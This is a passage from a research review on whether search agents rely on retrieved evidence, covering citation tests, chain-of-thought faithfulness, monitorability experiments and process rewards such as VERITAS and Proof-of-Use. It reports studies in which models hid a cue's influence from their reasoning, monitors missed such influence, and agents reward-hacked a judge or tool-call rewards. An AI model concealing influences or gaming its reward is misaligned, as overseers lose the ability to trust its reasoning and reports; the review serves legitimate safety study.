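When two pages support the same claim, the agent has to choose which to cite. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested whether presentation affects that choice. They gave GPT-5.4 a search tool and 130 everyday questions, and did no training of their own. From its transcripts, they selected 113 pairs of pages that had appeared in the same search and supported the same fact. A human reviewer confirmed this for 103 of the pairs.

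For each pair, they picked one page as the target and prepared two versions of it with the same facts, one in continuous prose and the other with headings and lists. They also varied which page came first. For each of the four combinations, GPT-5.4 wrote a new final answer while the rest of the transcript stayed the same.

The target page received 0.50 more citations per answer when it used headings and lists instead of prose (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one pair of government pages about passport rules, the target got no citations as prose but three or four in the structured version. The other page in each pair kept its citations on average. Formatting had a smaller and uncertain effect on whether the answer cited the target at all, at +4.5 percentage points (−1.4 to +10.4).

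An agent can therefore cite a page more often even though the page contains no more evidence. The extra citations may still be faithful, since headings and lists could also make the model rely on the page more. Selvam and Ghosh state that they measure visible credit, not reliance.

The order of the pages matters much less than ordinary citation data suggests. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search, but only 42.8% of those in fifth place. When the researchers moved the same page above its competitor, its chance of being cited rose by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In another 56 pairs, the move made no difference. Search engines tend to place better pages first, so a page's position can predict citations without causing them.

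This study also measured how much the results vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 wrote a second answer under identical conditions, it switched between citing and not citing the target in 15% of cases, and it cited the target the same number of times in only 61.7%. This randomness accounted for about 45% of the variation in the measured effects.

Variation on this scale can easily produce a false effect in a removal test. In the library example, the agent answers "1931" with probability 0.9 whether or not the newspaper article is there. One run with the article and one run without it will still disagree 18% of the time. Averaging 20 runs of each kind reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.09.

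Making the model always choose its most probable next word removes most of the randomness but also hides partial effects. If removing a page lowered the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model would still give the same answer.

### Giving evidence to a model that was wrong

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) limited the role of prior knowledge by testing each model on questions it had just answered wrongly from memory. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. The study tested four open models without training them further.

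For each question, they gave the model one of four kinds of evidence:

- None.
- Neutral text on a similar topic, containing neither the correct answer nor the model's wrong one.
- Partial evidence, from relevant documents that did not contain the correct answer.
- Complete evidence, from all the relevant documents, including a passage with the answer.

The study combined each kind of evidence with different ways of presenting the model's earlier error: omitted from the conversation, included as the model's tentative or confident answer, or insisted on by the user. This produced 26,665 test conditions over 709 questions.

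The models repeated their mistakes less often when given more relevant evidence. When the earlier answer was confident, they repeated it in 95.2% of responses without evidence, 81.8% with neutral text, 53.2% with partial evidence and 9.1% with complete evidence. Complete evidence also raised accuracy by 83.4 percentage points over neutral text. Since the models had previously got all these questions wrong, most of the gain must come from the text they received.

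The models differed widely, which the average does not show. The table gives the results with complete evidence. Both accuracy columns show the change, in percentage points, from a conversation that did not mention the earlier error.

| Model | Repeated its confident error | Accuracy change, confident error | Accuracy change, user insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.6% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.1% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
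| gpt-oss | 3.0% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 27.5% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Nemotron often kept its wrong answer even when given the correct one. When the user insisted, gpt-oss also became less accurate, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. A wrong or missing answer therefore doesn't always mean the model relied on memory.

The zero net change for Qwen3.5 also illustrates how much single runs vary. Adding the confident error made ten correct answers incorrect and ten incorrect answers correct. The study's one response per condition is enough to estimate average effects well, but not to tell whether the evidence changed a particular answer.

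In a smaller experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search for answers to 25 or 26 questions each. The researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36–46% of runs. When the agents were given the decisive passage directly, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a neutral passage. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A source can therefore fail to affect an answer because the agent never opens it, ignores it, or reaches its limit before answering.

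Changing all the evidence at once avoids the redundancy problem, since no second page is left to supply the same fact. But it can't show which page the model used, and Pagadala and colleagues state that their results do not establish which evidence a model relied on. To assess a particular citation, researchers would still have to change only the cited page.

### When the model already knows the fact

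Most people who use a research agent ask it some questions that it could answer correctly from memory. To test whether the agent relies on its sources when it may already know the answer, Cheng and colleagues took runs in which it had searched and answered correctly, and replaced the fact that gave the answer with a different one. If the agent still gave its original answer, the new fact had not influenced the answer.

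They compared a model they had only prompted to search with their own version of Search-R1, which they trained with reinforcement learning. Their reward also included a bonus for answering correctly without searching. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer.

| Model size and questions | Prompted only | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Natural Questions | 6.9% | 4.9% |
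| 3 billion parameters, 2WikiMultihopQA | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, Natural Questions | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, 2WikiMultihopQA | 7.9% | 5.0% |

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry about outcome rewards, that they train agents to search and then ignore what they find. The smaller model answered 14.2% of Natural Questions correctly without searching, and Search-R1 answered 35.2% correctly with search, so up to two-fifths of Search-R1's correct answers could be ones the model already knew. If it knew even half that many, the agent must often have followed the altered page over its own memory.

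The small differences between the columns matter less because each agent's score covers only the questions it searched for and got right, so the two scores cover different questions. The measure also counts any change in the answer, even if the agent became confused instead of adopting the new fact. Larger models know more and might keep their answers more often.

Relying heavily on retrieved text can also be a problem. *EchoSpec* found that Search-R1 deferred to repeated copies of a claim more often than its base model did, however many copies there were.

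Replacing a fact in the cited page also can't rule out what Guo and colleagues call prior-driven reasoning, in which an agent searches only to confirm its own answer. Such an agent will pass the test if it changes its answer whenever a page contradicts it. But when the page supports its answer, the agent may answer just as it would have without the page. To detect this, researchers also have to run the agent without that page or any other page that states the same fact.

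## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An agent can base its answer on its sources and still give a wrong account of how it got from them to the answer. To test the account, researchers either edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the agent mentions the cue in its reasoning. Both methods come from research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers.

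No study appears to have run either test in full on a search agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and similar tasks. Search tasks differ because the retrieved pages stay in the record next to the reasoning, so the agent can go back to them when its reasoning is missing or wrong.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed the first kind of test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). One version cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing part. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, gives this test as a formula. For step $i$ in a chain of $n$ steps, the score is

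$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the steps. Suppose a model gives "Halmby" a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning, but only 0.3 without its last thought. That thought scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability was already 0.85 without the thought, the score is about 0.06, and the thought mostly reported an answer the model had already settled on.

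Cutting the reasoning also shortens the text, and a model may benefit just from writing more before it answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore compares complete reasoning with cut reasoning and with neutral filler. If the filler works as well as the real reasoning, the content of the reasoning made no difference.

Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness varied by task and often declined as models became more capable (summarized in Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*). The decline makes sense because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out the steps. But Lanham and colleagues tested models that came before those trained to reason at length.

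Another version of the test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and lets the model continue. The result is harder to interpret because the model may notice the mistake. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent still gave nearly the same answer to 96% of science questions and 92% of general knowledge questions, but to only 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is often "theater", but also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer. In those runs, a reader could see the later reasoning correct the mistake.

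The figures are doubtful because the paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another, and the three percentages can't all come from 30 traces.

It is a clearer failure when a model corrects its answer without showing the correction in its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), which inserts reasoning that supports a different conclusion, found that some Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models made such "silent corrections", changing their final answer but not the position they took in their reasoning. It also found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, and that training in the style of reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful.

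### How the edit would work on a research agent

Suppose an agent has read Edda Varnholt's biography and written that it gives her birthplace as Halmby. A researcher replaces "Halmby" with "Korsund" in that thought, leaves the biography unchanged, and asks the agent where Varnholt was born. If the agent answers "Korsund", it followed its written thought. If it answers "Halmby", it may have remembered the town or reread the biography, so the test can't show that the original thought had no effect on the answer.

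A test using three different towns would separate these explanations. The researcher first asks the question without search to establish that the model remembers Halmby. The researcher then changes the town to Korsund in the biography and to Velm in the thought.

| Answer | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Halmby | The model's memory |
| Korsund | The biography |
| Velm | The written thought |

Even this test is limited, because an agent that notices the mismatch between its thought and the biography may reread the page, even though it would have relied on the thought in an undisturbed run.

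In *Search-G1*, Cheng and colleagues deleted the text that the agents had retrieved. Deleting the agents' reasoning as well changed the result in at most 7% of cases, so the reasoning alone can rarely have preserved the answer. This doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes when the agent still has the retrieved text.

Training experiments show that a search agent can do well without writing out its reasoning. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Search-R1 once with its usual instruction to reason whenever new information arrives and once with an instruction to search or answer directly. Without the required reasoning, average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy rose from 0.361 to 0.427 on HotpotQA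 but fell from 0.386 to 0.360 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The search queries may partly replace the missing thoughts. To search for "Edda Varnholt birthplace", an agent has to write down the architect's name, which then stays in the record for later steps. These results also don't show that the version trained to write thoughts ignores them. An agent may come to depend on its written thoughts even though a differently trained agent can work without any.

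Reasoning can also affect the answer by displacing searches. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) reports that Search-R1 scored slightly lower on average when trained with the model's thinking mode on. The agent searched less and wrote much more, and when the researchers doubled its reasoning limit, the agent used all the added length. Prompted agents in the same study generally did better with thinking on, so the harm may be specific to how Search-R1 learns.

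### Answering again from the evidence alone

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) removes all the reasoning before the final answer, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini without further training. While it searches, the agent keeps one list of what it still needs to find and another of what it has concluded. When the search ends, a fresh call to the same model receives only the question and the exact text of everything the agent has read, without the lists or the agent's proposed answer.

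In one illustrative run, the agent was asked to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It had read that Eleanor de Bohun was Humphrey's mother and Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it still proposed a wrong answer. The fresh call returned the correct answer, Mary de Bohun.

Diehl and Lim compared the two answers on HotpotQA questions, using agents that searched 5.23 million Wikipedia introductions. The table covers only runs in which the agent submitted a valid answer of its own. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

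| Model | Runs | F1, agent's own answer | F1, fresh call | Exact matches gained | Exact matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 909 | 43.62 | 64.83 | 254 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 409 | 55.02 | 61.90 | 55 | 20 |

The agents had often already collected what they needed when they gave a worse answer. Diehl and Lim attribute this to mistakes in the intermediate reasoning, which the fresh call does not receive. But the fresh call also gets every page at once, while the searching agent gets only its lists and the result of its last action at each step, so some of the gain may come from having the pages back rather than from losing the mistaken conclusions. The instructions also differ, and Diehl and Lim acknowledge that some of the change may be in the wording of the answers. Giving a second fresh call the same pages plus the agent's lists would isolate the effect of the reasoning.

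Another of their experiments gives better evidence that written notes affect what an agent does. For each HotpotQA question, the agent chose which of ten supplied paragraphs to read. When the researchers hid the lists it had written from later steps, Haiku read an average of 5.03 paragraphs instead of 2.52. The final answers, which again came from a fresh call, were about equally good (F1 of 73.91 without the lists and 72.64 with them). On MuSiQue, whose questions can require up to four paragraphs, hiding the lists lowered Haiku's F1 by 4.83 points. The notes influenced what the agent read and when it stopped, and on the harder MuSiQue questions this affected the answer.

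In this design, the notes explain the choice of pages but can't directly explain the answer. To check the answer, a reader needs only the question and the pages, though the model may still have answered from memory.

### Planting a cue

The second kind of test leaves the reasoning alone and changes the question. A typical version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option.
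3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) prints several such cues. One is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Others put the answer in a block of metadata or in code that appears to grade the response.

The standard reference for models that reason at length is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it had used 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8% for the same model. It suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and a possible provider update to the model between the studies. Even at the higher rate, the model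 did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the answers that the hint influenced. The gap between the two results shows how much the percentage depends on the choice of hint and judge.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives models hints for arithmetic problems. Mentioning a hint doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning explains the hint's influence, so the paper also alters the hints to measure their effect on the answer.

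In a test of a research agent, the cue could be a line of metadata on an unrelated retrieved page that marks "Korsund" as the answer. If the agent switched from Halmby to Korsund and credited the biography, its account would be false. The cue could not be ordinary evidence, because if the biography itself gave Korsund as the birthplace, an agent that wrote "the biography gives Korsund" would be reporting its source correctly.

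### Cues that arrive through a tool

The closest experiment to this test is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 open models the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue revealed a user preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, before a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A judge checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than only requiring it to mention the cue.

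They combine two rates. If a share $F$ of answers follow the preference, and the reasoning states the decision in a share $V$ of those, then the share that follow it without stating so is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

With $F$ at 0.5 and $V$ at 0.4, $U$ is 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through the tool. The gap in $V$ ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and $U$ was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool cues. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in $U$ for seven models and widened it for four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

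This is a warning for research agents, which get most of their information through tools. But the experiment doesn't fully establish that the cues caused the answers. Each preference has two sides, and the cues represent both equally, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it about half the time. The average match rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but some matches are probably still coincidences. If tool cues have less influence, a larger share of their matches will be coincidences, and in those cases there is no influence to disclose in the reasoning.

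The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models didn't choose to make it, and a user's politics is a different kind of influence from a fact on a web page. The result is therefore a reason to test search agents directly, but it doesn't provide a rate that applies to them.

### Why monitorability needs its own evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. A monitor can find faithful reasoning too difficult to judge, yet find enough in unfaithful reasoning to catch a problem.

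In one case study, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. When researchers removed an internal signal associated with finding a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random signals instead. This suggests that the signal played some part in the answers. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

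The jury unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow, even though it had all the information it needed to reject the claim. The functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen in the way the model described. The study is weaker evidence that a monitor can fail to use faithful reasoning, because the change in verdicts was only borderline significant and doesn't validate the written reasoning as a whole.

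In the second case study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a planted authority hint had changed. But a simple rule using only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore did not show whether the reasoning was faithful.

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models, measuring separately whether the models disclosed a cue's influence and whether a monitor detected it. In one example, a model openly used a misleading metadata cue, but the monitor accepted this as reasonable. False alarms were more common than misses. For Qwen3-14B, they estimate that in 54.7% of cases the model kept its answer despite the cue and the monitor flagged it anyway. They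 calculated this by multiplying the overall flag rate by the share of answers kept, so the true figure would be lower if the monitor flagged influenced answers more often than kept ones, as a useful monitor should.

### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests monitors in three ways. The first is to change the input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model. The second is to check whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to solve the problem, and the third is to check whether a monitor can detect a property of the output, such as reward hacking. The main score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 85% and clears 90% scores about 0.77, while one that flags everything scores 0.

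According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, the overall scores were roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests that leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. Their own study shows that this depends on how the influence reaches the model. They gave seven reasoning models a task with an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In one version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. The other version included the detail without those instructions.

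A monitor based on GPT-5, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning. The table shows how often it detected the detail's influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour. The last column shows the results with an added instruction that a developer might use to keep the model on topic.

| Task | Told to use and hide the detail | Detail simply present | Detail present, with on-topic instruction |
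|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates and similar | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in the worked examples, where the correct answer always appeared in the same position.

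A model told to hide something tends to reveal this by discussing the instruction in its reasoning, whereas a model swayed by a passing remark need not mention the remark at all. The on-topic instruction made detection even harder, and it barely reduced the remark's influence on everyday choices. The *Monitoring Monitorability* scores for details that were simply present were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 on the four tasks, in the order of the table.

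Detection improved when the model had to work something out before the detail could affect its choice. For some of the everyday choices, the researchers replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, linking the airline to a contractor fined for withholding overtime pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, because the models tended to write out the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15 links before they had to write out their reasoning, while six links were enough for the others. More capable models may therefore write out less of their reasoning.

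None of these tasks involved search, but a model can also recall Varnholt's birthplace without writing anything down. A monitor would probably miss that step for the same reason it missed the remark about the airline. It should do better at following how the agent identified the library's architect, because the agent has to put the architect's name in its next query.

### What readers of commercial products can see

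These tests need the model's raw reasoning, which a commercial product may not provide. Li, Ma and colleagues distinguish between the raw reasoning, a summary of it, and the explanation in the finished report. A summary can leave out hesitation and reversals and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland received raw reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b, but Anthropic's API returned only summaries of the reasoning from the three Claude 4.5 models. Finished research products also vary in how much of their work they show. One of the six agents that Zhan and colleagues audited showed no plans.

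If a summary of the reasoning doesn't mention a planted cue, an outside researcher can't tell whether the raw reasoning mentioned it. Editing tests are even harder to run, because the researcher has to replace part of the raw reasoning and let the model continue from there. For now, these tests are mostly limited to open models and to developers testing their own models.

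## Rewarding each step for using the evidence

An outcome reward gives equal credit to an agent that gets the answer "Halmby" from Edda Varnholt's biography and one that finds the biography but gives the same answer from memory. Process rewards try to distinguish these runs by also scoring the steps before the answer. The score can come from a judge that reads the text or from a test of how the model responds when its evidence changes.

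### Turning the text checks into a reward

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues build their three consistency checks into a training method called VERITAS. The reward for one run is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_{\text{EM}}R_{\text{EM}} + w_{\text{IT}}R_{\text{IT}} + w_{\text{TS}}R_{\text{TS}} + w_{\text{TA}}R_{\text{TA}}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is the exact-match score of the answer. The other terms are the information-think, think-search and think-answer checks. In the combined version, exact match has a weight of 1.0, information-think 0.05 and think-answer 0.02. Think-search has a weight of 0 because Search-R1 already did well on it and including it would add another weight to tune.

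If each part runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer with full marks on both checks scores 1.07, a correct answer with zero on both scores 1.00, and a wrong answer with full marks on both scores 0.07. The checks therefore mostly serve to rank attempts that are equally correct. When Zhou and colleagues raised either weight above 0.05, performance got worse.

The think-answer term is the substring match, and the information-think term comes from the small judge that imitates Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To train this judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhou and colleagues had Claude label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's runs. They trained it on 24,000 of these and tested it on the other 3,000, where its labels matched Claude's 89.9% of the time.

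In early trials, applying these rewards from the start improved the check scores but slightly lowered accuracy. The final method therefore rewards only exact match during the first pass through the training questions. Over the next half pass, it steadily raises the weights on the checks from zero to their full values, where they remain.

### What VERITAS changed

The table shows averages over seven sets of questions. All versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

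| Training | Exact match | Information-think | Think-search | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.764 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS, information-think reward | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| VERITAS, think-answer reward | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
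| VERITAS, information-think reward, no schedule | 0.433 | 0.766 | Not reported | Not reported |

The information-think version was more accurate than Search-R1 on all seven sets. Three further training runs with different random seeds averaged between 0.442 and 0.446, slightly below the headline figure but still above Search-R1. The comparison uses a single published Search-R1 model, though, so it is unclear how much Search-R1's accuracy would vary across training runs.

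The results for individual datasets don't fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning makes the answers more accurate. On Natural Questions, the information-think score rose by 17 percentage points and accuracy by 0.4. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the information-think score rose by only 0.5 points, but accuracy rose by 4.2, the largest accuracy gain on any dataset. The extra reward may have helped accuracy in some way that the check doesn't capture.

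The think-answer reward seems to add little. The version trained only on information-think improved its think-answer score as much as the version trained on think-answer.

Without the schedule, the information-think score rose further, to 0.766, but exact match was 0.433 instead of 0.447. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learns to satisfy the judge but becomes less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, since an exact match of 0.433 is no worse than Search-R1's. More than half of the 1.4-point gap between the two versions also comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, on which they differ by seven answers.

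Zhou and colleagues also found that, without the schedule, the agent stayed closer to its starting model and wrote less varied text. They take this as a sign that it explored less. An agent that really paid more attention to its passages but tried fewer ways of searching would produce the same figures. To show reward hacking, they would need examples of thoughts that pass the judge without making better use of the passages, and they don't give any.

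### One judge for training and testing

The rise from 0.608 to 0.697 may also depend on which model did the grading. Zhou and colleagues write that they used the small judge "for all subsequent RL training and evaluation". If so, the same model assigned the training reward and measured the improvement.

They discuss this risk of circularity and respond that a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the original comparison of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. But those agents never trained against the small judge, so this defence doesn't cover the scores for VERITAS. They also point to the small judge's good results on 100 pairs that one of them labelled by hand. These pairs came from the judge's own test set of Search-R1 trajectories, so they can't show how it performs on an agent that has learned to get high scores from it.

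If the small judge tends to pass any thought that opens with "Based on the search results", training would make that opening more common and raise the score even if the agent reasoned no better. The small judge is known to pass too many thoughts when the writing is unfamiliar. On Natural Questions, it passed 33.9% of the thoughts from the format-reward version of Search-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 24.1%. This 9.8-point difference is larger than the 8.9-point gain reported for VERITAS.

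The gain may still be real. The two judges differed by only 2.7 points on ordinary Search-R1 thoughts, and VERITAS thoughts may be more like these. Having Claude or a person regrade a few hundred VERITAS thoughts would largely settle the question, but the paper reports no such check.

The improvements in exact match and think-answer don't depend on the small judge. Exact match compares the answer with a reference, and think-answer is a word match that the information-think version never trained on. On 2WikiMultihopQA, that version's think-answer score rose from 0.644 to 0.872, so the agent became more likely to state its answer in its last thought.

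Even a perfect judge would only establish textual consistency, so an agent that answers "Halmby" from memory could still collect the full reward.

### How Proof-of-Use scores a run

Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to counter tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without depending on what its tools return. The software gives each returned page or paragraph an identifier. After every tool call, the agent must begin its next thought by stating "yes" or "no" to whether the response was helpful. If it states "yes", it must also list the identifiers of the pieces that helped.

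The *citation reward* for a step is +1 if the markers are well formed, the verdict and the citations agree, and every cited identifier exists in the response. Otherwise it is −1. The run's score is the average over its steps. For example, an agent that gives three verdicts, one of which cites an identifier that no tool returned, gets (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

This reward checks only the form of the citation. If a search returned both Varnholt's biography and a page about Korsund's harbour, an agent that wrote "yes" and cited the harbour page would still get +1.

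*The evidence-sensitive reward* tests whether the verdict depends on the content. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "yes" after the real response, and $q'$ the probability after the software has altered that response. Then

$$R_{\text{sens}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was "no"} \end{cases}$$

After a "yes", the software replaces the cited pieces with text on an unrelated topic. If the model's confidence that the response is helpful falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the reward is 0.50. If it stays at 0.80, the reward is 0.

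After a "no", the software does the reverse. It replaces one returned piece with a passage, written by a language model, that is relevant to the query but not necessarily true. If confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the reward is 0.35. The calculation takes little computation because it needs only the probability of one word, and in the main experiments the software tests only one step per run.

*The answer reward* combines two scores from language models. One measures how well the cited evidence supports the final answer, and the other how well the answer matches the reference. The balance shifts during training:

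$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar{c})}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is a running average of how often the agent is right, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the balance changes. For example, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, $\alpha$ is 0.88 when the agent is right 30% of the time, so support counts most, and falls to 0.12 when it is right 70% of the time, so correctness counts most.

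VERITAS uses the opposite order, rewarding correctness first and adding the process rewards later. Both groups report that their own order helps. Their different starting points may explain this, since VERITAS trains a base model directly, while Ma and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on example trajectories written by GPT-5.

The total reward is the average of the citation, evidence-sensitive and answer rewards, or −1 if the basic format is broken. A sound run on the Varnholt question might score 1, 0.50 and 1, for a total of 0.83. The run from memory can also score 0.83, because it cites the biography correctly, its verdict changes when unrelated text replaces the biography, and the biography supports the remembered answer.

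The reward also favours searching even when the agent doesn't need to. An agent that answers without calling a tool gets nothing for citations or support. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, a correct answer without a search would score 0.29, counting the sensitivity term as 0 because there is no step to test. A wrong answer could score 0.54 if its cited evidence supports it. The reward therefore encourages tool calls more directly than the standard formula does, although Ma and colleagues criticise earlier rewards for encouraging them.

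### Accuracy and ablations

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions. The model had four tools: web search, a browser, local document search and a knowledge graph. They compared it with Search-R1, DeepResearcher, and a version of DeepResearcher that they trained on the larger set of tools. Each cell gives the F1 score followed by an LLM judge's score, both out of 100.

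| Questions | Search-R1 | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher, more tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.9 / 63.0 | 52.8 / 64.3 | 50.3 / 61.7 | 54.9 / 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.6 / 47.9 | 59.7 / 66.6 | 61.2 / 67.4 | 68.3 / 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 45.4 / 60.0 | 39.6 / 61.9 | 37.9 / 58.7 | 45.5 / 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 / 76.2 | 78.4 / 85.0 | 76.0 / 82.1 | 77.6 / 89.6 |
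| MuSiQue | 26.7 / 27.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 23.0 / 26.5 | 29.0 / 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 / 57.6 | 71.0 / 72.8 | 68.9 / 70.4 | 69.5 / 74.6 |
| PopQA | 43.2 / 47.0 | 48.5 / 52.7 | 51.1 / 54.5 | 55.7 / 61.2 |
| Average | 49.2 / 54.2 | 53.9 / 61.8 | 52.6 / 60.2 | 57.2 / 67.4 |

By the judge's score, Proof-of-Use is the most accurate on every dataset. By F1, Search-R1 beats it on HotpotQA, and the original DeepResearcher beats it on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. The choice of measure may favour one system over another, because Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge's opinion of its answers, DeepResearcher on word overlap and Search-R1 on exact match.

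These gains can't all be credited to the evidence rewards, because the other agents didn't learn from GPT-5's trajectories. Fine-tuning on those trajectories alone gave an average F1 of only about 36, so imitation is not enough to explain the difference. But the table doesn't include an agent fine-tuned on the GPT-5 trajectories and then trained with only the standard format and answer rewards, which would isolate the effect of the evidence rewards.

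The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, give limited evidence that the agent learned to rely on supporting evidence. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance, which Ma and colleagues take as confirmation of that reliance. Replacing the shifting balance between support and correctness with a fixed average slowed learning and worsened the final result. Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed. However, these results track performance, and an agent can become more accurate for other reasons. Ma and colleagues also trained a version without the evidence-sensitive reward, but they don't discuss how it performed.

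Proof-of-Use handled unfamiliar tools well. On two sets of biomedical questions, with a medical search tool it had never used in training, it scored 45.6 and 48.7, nearly 7 points more than DeepResearcher on each. The deliberately irrelevant tool that had hurt DeepResearcher lowered Proof-of-Use's scores by only 1.7 and 0.4 points, though this again concerns which tools it chooses, not how it uses what they return.

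### What the perturbation leaves untested

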